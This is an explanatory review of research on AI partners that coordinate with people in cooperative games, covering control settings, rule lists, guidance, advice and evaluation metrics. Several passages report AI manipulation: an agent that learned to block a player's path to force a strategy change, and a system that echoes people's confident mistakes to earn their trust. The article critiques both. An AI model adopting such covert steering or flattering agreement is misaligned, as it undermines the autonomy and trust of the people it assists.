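The researchers first checked that the agent was a competent partner at the neutral setting. In a test with 59 people, teams scored higher in four of the five original kitchens with this agent than with one trained by self-play. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook has to do all three jobs, so varying the bonuses added no useful variety to the agent's training.

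Another 116 people then played with three versions of the agent. They could choose the settings of one, see but not change the random settings of another, and neither see nor change those of the third. They rated each partner after every round on a 21-step scale.

Players could see the settings of both of the first two versions, and they rated the two as equally predictable, with a difference of only 0.01 steps after adjustment for the score and the settings. But they rated the partner they controlled 0.94 steps higher for effectiveness and 0.83 steps higher for enjoyment. Each extra soup raised enjoyment by 0.63 steps, so control added about as much enjoyment as 1.3 extra soups in a round. Players were also most likely to choose the controllable partner for their final round, even though they earned a bonus for every soup.

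Letting players choose the settings also raised their expectations. Each one-step drop in how closely players thought a partner followed its settings went with a drop in enjoyment of 0.57 steps when the settings were fixed and about 0.73 steps when players had chosen them. A control that the assistant obeys only some of the time may annoy players more than having no control over the same behaviour.

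In three kitchens, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as players wanting a predictable partner. Players may also have discouraged a job because they wanted to do it themselves. The researchers did not ask them why. The reason matters to a designer because only the second explanation requires the assistant to leave the job to the player.

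### Rules in ordinary language

A control panel covers only the behaviours its designers thought of. Ordinary language allows many more, but until recently it was difficult to turn a sentence into a policy. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, did this by using an instruction to shape a Hanabi agent's training. One instruction was to play cards when the agent's partner pointed out their colour, and another was to play them when the partner pointed out their number.

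For every combination of the partner's last move and a possible response, the researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether the instruction supported that response. They turned the answers into probabilities, with each "yes" making a response e^β times as likely as a "no". During training, the agent chose the action with the highest value of

*Q* + λ log *p*

where *Q* is the agent's estimate of the future score and *p* is the probability from the language model. Taking the logarithm turns the factor e^β into β, so a "yes" adds λβ points to an action's value compared with a "no". The agent could still break the instruction if doing so promised more than λβ extra points. A sentence that looked like a rule had become a weight.

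The instructions cost almost nothing in score. Playing with their own copies, the instructed agents averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points, compared with 23.96 for an agent trained in the same way without an instruction. Ten people then played one game each with the ordinary agent, one instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and another whose instruction they had read:

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
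|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instruction unknown to the player | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instruction known to the player | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The sample was tiny, but the difference was large. The instruction helped only when the player knew about it, so much of the value of an explicit rule may come from telling the player what it is. Hu and Sadigh wrote the instructions before training and the players had to adapt to them, so the agents did not serve the players' own plans. When the researchers added an instruction to an agent that was already trained, its own play got worse and its coordination hardly improved.

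Coding agents, which pair a language model with tools for writing and running programs, have removed much of this difficulty. Chirra and colleagues gave such agents a written set of the Hanabi conventions human players use and up to two hours to write a policy as program code. They then paired each policy with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-written program that follows the same conventions. Policies that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without the conventions averaged 14.87 points, and those it wrote with them averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot average together.

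The conventions made little difference when the policies played with bots trained on records of human games. Fable's policies scored 19.34 without the conventions and 18.17 with them, while GPT-6 Astra's scored 17.02 without them and 17.87 with them. Following a rule precisely helps most when the partner follows it too. Some weaker models could not apply the conventions at all. When GPT-5.6 Luna's policies played with copies of themselves, they scored 13.82 without the conventions and 1.54 with them.

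The best results came from combining rules with training. The researchers trained a neural network by self-play and penalised it for departing from the coded policy's moves. With Astra's code as the guide, the network scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games. These partners were all programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. The conventions also define what a hint means rather than whose plan comes first, but a model that can turn pages of them into code should have no trouble coding a rule like "leave the player's target alone".

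Written rules still have to settle conflicts between a player's strategy and the team's score. In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) drew up 24 short rules of action for workplace teams, based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 papers. Designers can train an agent to follow the rules meant for it or put them in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any conversation. One rule is to adapt to the human's characteristics, and another is to correct agents that stray from the team's goals. If a player's habits lower the score, an assistant that adapts to them is also straying from the team's goal, and the guidelines don't rank the two rules. Ten further experts thought the guidelines could help teams avoid problems, which is a reasonable test of a checklist for designers, but an assistant in a fast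 game needs more exact rules.

### A rule list taken from human herders

Designers can also find exact rules by watching what people do. In a herding game, two players drive cattle into a circle in the middle of a field. The animals move away from anyone who comes within 10 metres. The comparison by bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, included an agent that chooses animals by a short list of rules based on earlier observations of human herders:

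1. Choose the animal that is closest in angle. If it is closer to the other herder, skip it and try the next one. If every animal is closer to the other herder, choose the one furthest from them.
2. If other animals lie in nearly the same direction from the circle, within 20 degrees, go to the furthest one first and collect the rest on the way back.
3. When the animal is in the circle and has stopped moving, wait a second and choose again.

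The first step has a deference rule, with an exception that keeps the agent from standing idle when the rule excludes every animal. The Omit rule had no such exception for targets the player could not reach.

Sixty-two students each played with one of three agents. One followed the rule list, another had learned by self-play, and the third had learned by practising with the rule-based agent. All three moved the same way once they had chosen an animal. The researchers measured how closely each agent's choices and paths resembled those of human pairs in the same game. The rule-based agent came closest, followed by the agent that had practised with it and then the self-play agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule-based agent's paths overlapped with typical human paths by 0.069 more than those of the agent that had practised with it, and by 0.118 more than those of the self-play agent.

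This is only modest support for rules. The list came from human behaviour, which gave it an advantage on a test of similarity to people. The second agent had learned to finish the task alongside a humanlike partner, which may require doing what the partner doesn't. The researchers didn't compare the teams' speed or the players' preferences. The agents also made little difference to how people played. People's paths were about equally typical with all three agents, and their choices differed only with five animals, when people with the rule-based agent chose more typically than those with the second. The study does show that a few readable rules can reproduce much of how people divide up a task, without any training.

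Even in this short list, two sensible rules can conflict. Suppose the agent chooses a nearby animal in step 1, and another animal stands behind it, right next to the player. Step 2 sends the agent to the further animal first. As published, step 2 does not check again whether that animal is closer to the player, so the agent may go after one the player was about to collect.

### A rule list for the kitchen

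For the shared kitchen, a designer might write:

1. If the player asks for something, do it.
2. Leave alone any pot, dish or soup that the player has started on or is walking towards.
3. If the player is probably working alone, work at your own counter. If the player is probably working the line, take the other end of it.
4. Among the actions that remain, choose the one that should earn the team the most points.

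The assistant applies the rules in order, and each one removes some of its options. Rule 2 would have stopped the assistant in Yu and colleagues' tomato kitchen from spoiling its partner's soups by adding onions. Rule 3 still requires the assistant to infer its partner's intent. With the scores in the earlier example, "probably working alone" means a probability above two thirds.

Suppose the player is working alone, has put two onions in a pot and has gone to fetch the third, which will take eight steps. The assistant is standing next to this pot holding an onion, and its own pot is empty and six steps away. An assistant that considered only the score might drop the onion into the player's pot so that the soup started cooking eight steps sooner. Rule 1 does not apply, because the player has not asked for help. Rule 2 excludes the player's pot. Under rule 3 the assistant goes to its own counter,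 and under rule 4 it puts the onion in the empty pot there. The player finishes the soup they started, and the delay lowers the team's score only if it pushes a delivery past the end of the round.

Suppose the player changes plans and starts passing onions across the middle counter instead of returning to the pot. Under rule 3, the assistant should take the onions and cook them, but the only pot within easy reach holds the player's two onions, and rule 2 still protects it. The assistant stands holding an onion while the player passes more. Putting rule 3 above rule 2 would solve this, but it would also let the assistant use the player's pots whenever it wrongly believed that the player had joined the line. A narrower fix is to treat a passed onion as permission to use the pot.

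The same rule can also do harm when no other rule conflicts with it. For example, the round has 30 steps left, and the player is 15 steps from the pot, bringing back the third onion. Soup takes 20 steps to cook, so the player's soup would be ready after 35 steps, too late to count. The assistant is three steps from the pot with an onion. If it added the onion, the soup would be ready after 23 steps, with seven left to serve it. Rule 2 forbids this, so the team loses the 20 points.

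The designer can change rule 2 to protect the player's pots only while the player still has time to finish the soup. The assistant then has to estimate how quickly the player will finish. If it underestimates the player's speed, it will take over a soup the player could have finished, which is the kind of steal the rule was meant to prevent.

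## What to do when the player's plan is a poor one

Under the rule list for the kitchen, the assistant works at its own counter whenever the player is working alone, even though the assembly line would score more. An assistant with this information has four options. It can follow the player's plan and accept the lower score. It can start on the better plan in case the player notices and joins in. It can propose the better plan openly, in words or with a mark on the screen. Or it can arrange things so that the player drifts into the better plan without hearing a proposal.

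### How likely the player must be to switch

Suppose the player is already working alone and will carry on unless the assistant does something. The assistant can stay at its own counter for a certain 60 points, or go to the line for 80 if the player joins it and 40 if not. Let *p* now be the probability that the player switches. Going to the line pays only if

80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 60, which simplifies to *p* > 1/2

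The threshold was one third when the assistant was guessing which plan the player had already chosen. Staying at its own counter was also risky then, because the player might have been waiting at the line. Staying is safe in this case, so the alternative has to be more promising.

The threshold rises if the player dislikes redirection as much as losing *d* points. If any attempt bothers the player, even one they ignore, the assistant needs 40 + 40*p* − *d* > 60, or *p* > (20 + *d*) / 40. If only giving in bothers them, it needs (80 − *d*)*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 60, or *p* > 20 / (40 − *d*).

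| Dislike of redirection | Threshold if any attempt bothers the player | Threshold if only switching does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 10 points | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 15 points | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 20 points | 1 | 1 |

If the dislike amounts to 20 points, it cancels everything the line would gain, so there is no reason to redirect even a player who is certain to switch.

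A short attempt is a much better bet than a whole round at an empty line. If the assistant gives up after a tenth of the round, a failed attempt loses the team only about 2 points. If the player switches at the end of the attempt, the team gains about 18 points over the remaining nine tenths, less the same 2. The attempt is therefore worthwhile when 18*p* > 2, or *p* > 1/9, where *p* is the probability that the player switches. (These point values are averages, since a kitchen produces whole soups.) The threshold also falls if the switch lasts. When a player who switches will stay on the line for four rounds, success is worth 80 points, and even an attempt that wastes a whole round is worthwhile if *p* is above one fifth.

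### Showing a better plan by acting on it

Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, tested whether an assistant can redirect people through its movements alone. In their game, the player and the assistant chase two targets in separate passages of a maze. The targets move as fast as the player, so the team can catch one only by closing in from both sides. Neither team member can turn back, so they have to settle on the same target early. It is hard to see which target is the better choice. For example, the shorter passage may have a side exit that the target can reach before the assistant cuts it off.

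The researchers built three assistants on one planner. They differ in a single assumption about how the player chooses a target:

- The **supportive** assistant assumes that the player's target will never change, whatever the assistant does. It works out which target the player wants and helps to catch it.
- The **explicit-guidance** assistant assumes that the player will go for the best target, which the game points out on the screen.
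- The **implicit-guidance** assistant assumes that the player will watch its movements, infer its target and switch to that one.

To predict that switch, the implicit-guidance assistant uses Bayes' rule to model how the player will interpret its moves. The more a move makes sense for one target and not the other, the more likely the player is to adopt that target. Two of the three routes from the assistant's starting point are detours. The middle route is the shortest way to either target, so taking it gives the player no clue.

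Suppose the upper detour adds two steps on the way to the upper target and three on the way to the lower one. The researchers used the Boltzmann model for this inference with β set to 5, and each step lowers the score by 1 point. The one-step difference makes the detour about e⁵, or 148, times as likely from an assistant that wants the upper target as from one that wants the lower. The assistant gives up 2 points to make its aim almost unmistakable, at least to a player who reasons as the model predicts. The supportive assistant would never take the detour, because it assumes that the player won't respond.

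One hundred adults in Japan played five mazes with each assistant, in random order. The researchers excluded three people who failed simple checks. Teams with either guiding assistant caught the best target significantly more often than teams with the supportive one, and the two guiding assistants did not differ significantly. The pattern was the same in mazes with two winding passages and in mazes with a side exit. The paper shows the capture rates only in a bar chart. Its overall test (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻³³) treats each person's five mazes as independent, which overstates the certainty, but a stricter test would almost certainly reach the same conclusion.

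After each set of mazes, players rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they had the initiative. The average ratings, which again appear only in a chart, were significantly higher with implicit than with explicit guidance. Players also found the explicit-guidance assistant harder to work with, perhaps because it put more information on the screen.

Implicit guidance therefore seems to bring the benefit of explicit guidance while taking away less of the player's sense of control. But the comparison put explicit guidance at a disadvantage, because that assistant assumed the player would choose the best target, whatever the player did. It gave no help to a player who went after the other target. An assistant that pointed out the best target and then followed the player's choice might have earned much better ratings.

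It is also doubtful that the players kept the initiative. They evidently responded to the implicit-guidance assistant's movements, but did not find its target significantly easier to identify than the supportive assistant's. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people may not recognise guidance as the assistant's intention. If so, some players followed a hint they had not noticed. The feeling of control can be misleading, as Wen and colleagues showed in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. People in their experiment used two keys to move a dot into a square. When a computer secretly stopped the dot from moving away from the square, they did better and reported more control over the dot.

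Finally, these players had no reason to prefer either target. They chose badly because the mazes were confusing, and poor plans that come from confusion are the easiest to correct. A player who works alone because they enjoy it may understand an assistant's signal and still ignore it.

### Advice that the player may refuse

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that openly recommending the best action can leave the player worse off than giving no advice, even though the player is free to turn the recommendation down.

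In one example, a user first chooses left or right. Going left ends the task with 0.5 points, while going right leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 point and right wins 1. The best policy is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, and would pick at random if they reached the second choice.

Now an assistant recommends going right both times, and the user accepts each recommendation with probability α. With probability 1 − α, the user rejects the first one, goes left and gets 0.5. With probability α, the user accepts it and faces the second choice. There the user goes right with probability α + (1 − α)/2, which makes the second choice worth α points on average. The total is

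(1 − α)/2 + α²

This is more than 0.5 only when α is above one half:

| Chance of accepting each recommendation | Average points with the best policy as advice | Points without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A user who follows half of a plan that works only as a whole loses out. In the kitchen, for example, a player might agree to leave their onions on the middle counter for the assembly line, then change their mind and go back to an empty pot. An assistant that expects this should recommend the plan the player can finish with the help they are likely to accept, even if a better plan exists.

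Dieckow and Murena's solution is to include the user's behaviour in the assistant's planning. The assistant chooses the recommendation with the best expected result, given how likely the user is to reject it and what they would do instead. If it knows both, its advice never lowers the expected result. If it doesn't, it starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down from the user's choices.

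They tested this on simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid while certain landmarks attracted or repelled them. For users who accepted no more than 30% of recommendations, the assistant did significantly better than one that always recommended the best move, and about as well as one that knew the users' true habits. It did worst when it greatly overestimated how often users would accept. When users became less willing to accept recommendations over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its recommendations for the critical moments. People may behave less consistently than these users, whose probability of accepting followed a formula.

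A player's willingness to take advice may also depend on the advice they have already had. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who makes a series of decisions after seeing an AI system's recommendations. The person follows their own judgement when confident, and when unsure accepts the recommendation with a probability equal to the share of their confident decisions on which the AI system agreed with them. In this model, an AI system that contradicts the person's confident decisions therefore makes them less likely to accept its help when they are unsure.

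Suppose a person is right half the time when unsure, and the AI system is right 80% of the time in those cases. If the system contradicts 10% of the person's confident decisions, the person accepts 90% of its advice when unsure and is right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77% of those cases. If it contradicts 40%, the person accepts 60% of its advice when unsure and is right in 68% of those cases.

Amin and colleagues therefore trained two models. One learned to match people's answers where people tend to be confident, and the other learned to be correct where they tend to be unsure. For each decision, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model is more confident. The researchers tested the system on sorting photographs into five kinds of everyday object, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which people often confuse. They simulated the final decisions using the accuracy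 and confidence of people who had labelled 500 of the images.

| Source of advice | Accuracy of the AI system alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.1% |
| One model trained to be accurate | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, chosen case by case | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The improvement of 6 percentage points over the standard model is substantial, but it depends on the assumption that confident people never accept a correction, so contradicting them can only reduce their trust. Real players sometimes change their minds, and the mistakes they are confident about may be the ones most worth correcting.

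The method also raises a question of honesty, because the model that matches people's answers learns their mistakes too. In the kitchen, an assistant built this way might endorse a confident player's decision to work alone so that the player would trust its later advice on something else. Staying silent might preserve the same trust without misleading anyone, but the system in this experiment always had to recommend something.

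### Testing whether the player will follow

All these calculations need an estimate of how willing the player is to change course. The assistant can get one by making a small attempt to shift the player's plan and watching how the player responds.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis et al., 2017) studies this problem with a robot that shares control with the person steering it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a summary of this line of work, gives an example in which the person pushes a joystick towards the bottle on the left although another bottle is the better choice. The robot first moves straight ahead. If the person changes their input to follow, the robot treats them as adaptable and guides them to the better bottle. If they keep pushing left, the robot goes to the left bottle to keep their trust.

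The researchers tested the method with 51 people, comparing it with a robot that always went to the best goal and one that helped people reach the goal they wanted. Teams did significantly better with the adaptive robot than with the one that followed people's wishes, because many people were willing to change goals. Their trust in the two robots was similar. This is encouraging for an assistant that suggests a better plan, provided it gives way when the player insists.

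The kitchen example shows how soon the assistant should do so. Suppose half of all players are adaptable and have a 0.8 probability of joining the line each time the assistant spends a tenth of a round trying, while the other half never join. Each attempt loses about 2 points, and a success gains 2 points for every tenth of the round that remains.

| Attempt | Belief that the player is adaptable | Chance that the attempt works | Average gain or loss |
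|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | +5.2 points |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.13 | +0.1 points |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.03 | −1.6 points |

The first attempt is clearly worthwhile. The second is barely worthwhile, so even slight annoyance would outweigh its benefit. A third would be a mistake. An assistant in this position should try once, and perhaps twice if the player may not have noticed the first attempt.

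Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, built a robot that keeps updating its estimate of a person's willingness to comply. The person steers it across a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes and slippery squares. After a fall, the team loses 10 points and returns to the start. Fog covers part of the lake, and the person identifies slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear areas but only 40% in fog. The robot's accuracy is 75% everywhere, so either of them can have the poor plan.

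In a first experiment, 29 people tried five styles of robot intervention: doing nothing, blocking a risky move with or without an explanation, and replacing the move with one of the robot's own, with or without an explanation. The robot used the same simple rule to decide when to intervene, and it backed off if the person kept insisting. Teams scored highest when the robot replaced risky moves, but most people's least favourite style was replacement without an explanation. Their favourite was blocking with an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve the score.

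The adaptive robot estimates how likely the person is to comply and updates that estimate after every intervention. In the simplest version, the robot starts as if it had already seen one acceptance and one refusal. After one real acceptance and three real refusals, its estimate is 2 out of 6, or 33%. The robot then simulates many possible continuations, including the person's likely reactions, and chooses whether to go along with the person, block the move or take over.

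In a second experiment with 25 people, teams scored significantly higher with this robot than with the simple rule. Seventeen people (68%) liked it best, five preferred the simple rule and three did not answer. Nobody ranked the third robot first, which used the same method to make the team fail. The 17-to-5 split between the two helpful robots is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), though the sample was small and came from one university.

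The adaptive robot also planned further ahead than the simple rule did, so its success does not come only from estimating compliance. But the estimate probably helped, because in simulation the robot beat a version that planned ahead without a model of the person, especially when the simulated person was unskilled.

### Steering the player

An assistant can also change what the player does without proposing anything. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Overcooked agents to do this using only recordings of people playing together. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try out actions during training, so it has to work out from recorded games which actions would have led to more reward.

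The researchers then changed the scoring without telling the human partners. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the person delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. A person who followed the ordinary rules would therefore choose a poor plan.

In the first kitchen, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk away. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used a plate this way, but some people had put plates down by mistake, and others had picked up a nearby plate and used it. The agent learned how to get a plate near its partner from the mistakes, and learned from the pickups that a plate there tends to lead to a delivery.

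Ten people played with the finished agents. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with this agent averaged 220 points when the person's deliveries earned double, about 50% more than teams whose agent was trained with the next best method. They averaged 165 points in the kitchen with the tomato bonus, about twice as many as other teams.

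A second agent also estimated its partner's strategy from recent moves. Tomato soup again earned double, and the agent blocked its partner's way when the partner headed for the onions. When the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. The researchers wanted the agent to change the person's strategy for the rest of the game, so that it would not have to keep blocking.

They checked this by pairing the agents with a script that always picked onions. All the agents scored about the same with the script, so the new agent's advantage depended on having a partner who could change. They also note that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because any team has to fill a pot and wait for the first soup before it earns anything.

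A plate on the counter gives the player another option, which they can ignore without losing anything, but an agent that stands in front of the onions takes an option away. The kitchen's rule list wouldn't prevent the agent from doing this, since it covers the player's pots, dishes and soups but not their path.

Micah Carroll, who led the original Overcooked experiments, objected to the blocking in an interview with Science News Explores. Carroll said it may be fine in a game where the agent is only trying to score points for the team, but an AI system that blocked people's access to places or information could be dangerous even if its aim was to help. Carroll's main complaint is that people have no good way to tell an AI system which kinds of influence they accept. Somebody might be "okay with an AI trying to argue for a specific strategy" but not with being forced to follow it.

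A designer could meet part of this objection with a setting like those on McDonald and Gonzalez's control panel. The player would choose whether the assistant may only follow, may also leave helpful objects nearby, may make suggestions, or may get in the way. Enforcing that choice would be difficult. Hong and colleagues' agent learned to block people without being programmed to, because blocking earned more reward, and an agent trained in the same way could learn forms of influence that the settings don't cover. The designer would have to penalise interference during training or rule it out with a fixed instruction, such as never standing on the player's shortest path to wherever they are walking.

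A simpler alternative in this experiment is to tell the player about the bonus. The players wanted points, so if they had known about it, most would presumably have changed their plan themselves, and the agent could have spent its time cooking. Steering makes more sense when there is no time to talk or the player can't take in a message, and players in fast games tend to overlook messages.

Hong and colleagues also warn that an agent that misjudges what people value would push them towards worse results, and compare this to recommender systems that keep people on social media. An assistant that tracks only the team score makes this mistake whenever a player works alone for pleasure. Asking once would usually reveal the player's reason, which steering would ignore.

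### When a failed plan harms other people

The case for leaving players alone is strongest in games, where the players only lose points if their plan is poor. Elsewhere, a poor plan may harm someone outside the team. The frozen lake is a simplified version of a search-and-rescue mission in which an operator steers a robot through smoke. If the operator insists on a bad route, the person waiting for rescue, who had no say in the plan, has to wait longer. The operator's satisfaction with the robot matters much less there than in a game.

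Harm to others doesn't always favour intervention, though. Suppose the kitchen's scores stood for a task in which failure does outsiders harm equivalent to 60 points. If this harm occurs whenever the team does not use the best plan, following the player is worth 60 − 60 = 0, and a failed attempt to redirect the player is worth 40 − 60 = −20. The attempt is now worthwhile when 80*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0, so the threshold falls from 50% to 20%. But if the player's plan is safe and only a clash between the team members causes harm, following is still worth 60, and the threshold rises to 80%. For example, a surgeon's second-best technique may be safe, but it is unsafe for an assistant to start on a different one halfway through.

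An assistant that can take control doesn't need the player to agree, so whether it should overrule them depends on who is more likely to be right. On the frozen lake, that changes from square to square. In fog, the robot is right 75% of the time and the person only 40%, so the robot has good reason to overrule them. In clear areas, the person is right 90% of the time, so overruling them would usually replace a better judgement with a worse one.

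In the photograph experiment, the pair of models was right 82.6% of the time by itself and 75.1% of the time when simulated people could reject its advice. Losing 7.5 percentage points of accuracy is reasonable if it lets people make the final decision about a dog's breed, but it would be hard to defend in a task where every extra error injured somebody.

Even then, the team can agree in advance on when the assistant may take over. A rescue team, for example, can agree before the mission that the operator steers in clear air and that the robot may overrule them in smoke. The operator then knows when to expect the robot's influence and has accepted that specific kind of influence, as Carroll suggests people should be able to. The robot should still explain itself each time it overrules the operator. Explanations didn't raise the scores on the frozen lake, but most people preferred a robot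 that gave them, and an operator who resents the robot may switch it off before it is needed.

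## Choosing metrics and testing the assistant with people

A designer needs several measures, chosen so that a trick that improves one makes another worse. Suppose the player in the shared kitchen works alone while the assistant stands idle at the assembly line. The assistant takes none of the player's pots, the player serves every soup, and nothing disturbs the player's plan. By those three measures, standing idle is at least as good as cooking at the other counter. Only the team score is worse, at 40 points instead of 60.

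### What the game records

The team score is easy to collect, but it doesn't show who did the work. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), 29 people each played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same self-play agent. The analysis covers 23 of them, because six were inactive or left the page. The number of dishes per round did not change significantly, but the players delivered more of them over time. The researchers think the agent could do most of the work alone, so its skill masked any improvement in the players. Pairs of people, who had no such partner, improved steadily.

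Counting the player's own deliveries or points fills this gap, but the count can rise because the assistant helped or because it stopped working. In the kitchen, a player makes two soups when the assistant is idle. When both cook at their own counters, they make three in total, and the player averages one and a half. The player's count is therefore higher with the idle assistant, even though the team makes fewer soups.

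Counts of interference come closer to measuring what players complain about. Mayer and colleagues counted how often the agent stole a target the player wanted and how often their paths crossed. Steals put players off an agent when targets were scarce, but crossed paths had no clear effect. Players evidently mind an agent getting in their way less than one taking something they wanted. Neither count covers an agent's failure to help, such as when an assistant ignores an onion that the player left on the counter for it.

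The most direct measure is how much of the player's plan the team carried out. The researcher has to record the plan before play starts, because a plan reconstructed afterwards from the player's moves will always look fully carried out. Players can state the plan in a sentence or mark it on the screen, as in the maze game. They may later abandon a step because the assistant blocked it or because they had a better idea. Asking a short question about each abandoned step can distinguish the two.

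### Workload and frustration

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare these six factors in pairs, and the overall score is an average weighted by how often they pick each one. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average, known as the Raw TLX.

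Either average can hide the rating that matters most here. Suppose a player gives two assistants these ratings from 0 to 100, where a higher number is always worse:

| | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 38.3 |
| Assistant B | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 38.3 |

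Assistant B saves the player thought and effort but is far more frustrating, and the average scores are identical. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) repeats an earlier warning that averages can hide such differences. Researchers should report frustration separately. They should also check whether a high score on the performance item means success or failure. On the seven-point form in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), it means success, so researchers have to reverse that score before averaging it with the others.

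The frustration item covers the task as a whole, so it can pick up frustration with the controls or the clock. Comparing two assistants in the same task removes much of this effect, and adding a question about the assistant itself removes more. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers two questionnaires with more detail. One covers how cooperative the partner seemed. The other has separate ratings for the team as a whole, the partner's support and the player's own contribution, which should identify players who feel well helped but superfluous. Across three studies with 409 people, the questionnaires distinguished between better and worse partners.

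### Forced choice and the Bradley-Terry model

People use rating scales differently, and one player's 5 may be another's 3. A forced choice avoids this by asking only which of two assistants the player would rather play with. The Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into a scale. It gives each assistant a utility *U*, a number for how much players like it, and assumes that

ln(P(choose X) / P(choose Y)) = *U*(X) − *U*(Y)

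When targets were scarce in the experiment by Mayer and colleagues, 67% of the players who compared Bottom-Feeder with Delay chose Bottom-Feeder. This gives Bottom-Feeder a utility lead of ln(0.67 / 0.33) ≈ 0.71, where zero would mean an even split. Only about 29 people made this comparison, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 1.48, or from 48% to 81% of choices. Because the interval includes zero, the result is still compatible with no preference.

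Leads in the model add up, so a researcher can rank assistants that no player has compared directly. This also makes the model easy to check. In the same condition, 77% chose Omit over Delay, a lead of 1.21, and 62% chose Delay over Divide, a lead of 0.49. Omit should then lead Divide by 1.70 and win 85% of their comparisons. It won only 57%. With groups this small, chance could produce such a gap, and a search through ten pairs will find some mismatch. But a real gap would mean that players like different assistants for different reasons, which one number per assistant cannot represent.

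Mayer and colleagues used models of this type to predict choices, adding a constant for any preference for whichever agent came first. When targets were plentiful, this constant was 1.07 in the model based on ratings, so a player who rated two agents identically would choose the first one about 75% of the time. In the model based on game measurements, it was only 0.23 and may have been zero. One explanation is that players rated the second agent more generously than their choices justified. Because the researchers varied the order, this effect did not favour any particular agent, but it would have distorted a study that always showed the new assistant last.

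A forced choice between two assistants always produces a winner, even when both are bad, so researchers should also ask whether the player would rather have no assistant.

### Predicting preferences without people

Tests with people are slow, so a measure that predicts players' preferences from games between bots would be useful. Siu and colleagues looked for one in their 2025 Hanabi study. They had each bot in a large pool play 125 games with every other bot and calculated ten measures from the results. They then chose eight of the bots to play with 241 people.

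Each person played four games with one bot and four with another. The researchers chose the two bots and their order at random, and players knew them only as the "first bot" and "second bot". The first game with each was practice. After each set of four games, players rated eight statements, and the researchers added up the ratings for six of them, on topics such as teamwork, trust and predictability, to get a teamwork rating out of 35. The study paid players $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score, which gave them a good reason to care about the score.

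The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the teamwork rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The researchers calculated each correlation with and without RandomBot because it chose its moves at random and was so unlike the other bots.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Final score with the human player | 0.35 | 0.20 |
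| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained versions of itself | – | 0.23 |
| Score with other kinds of bot | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| Variety of its moves | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Variety of its replies to its partner's moves | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Coordination between one move and the next | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Context independence | −0.03* | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |
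| Playing a card it knows will fail | 0.33 | 0.06* |
| Playing a card it knows will succeed | 0.42 | 0.17 |

*Not statistically significant.

The two variety measures are entropies, −Σ *p* ln *p*. For one, *p* is the proportion of the bot's moves that are of each kind, and for the other it is the proportion of each pairing of a partner's move with a reply. A bot that always discards has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 20 possible moves equally often has an entropy of ln 20, about 3.0. Coordination is the mutual information between one player's move and the partner's next move. Context independence is high when a move tends to mean the same thing whatever the state of the game.

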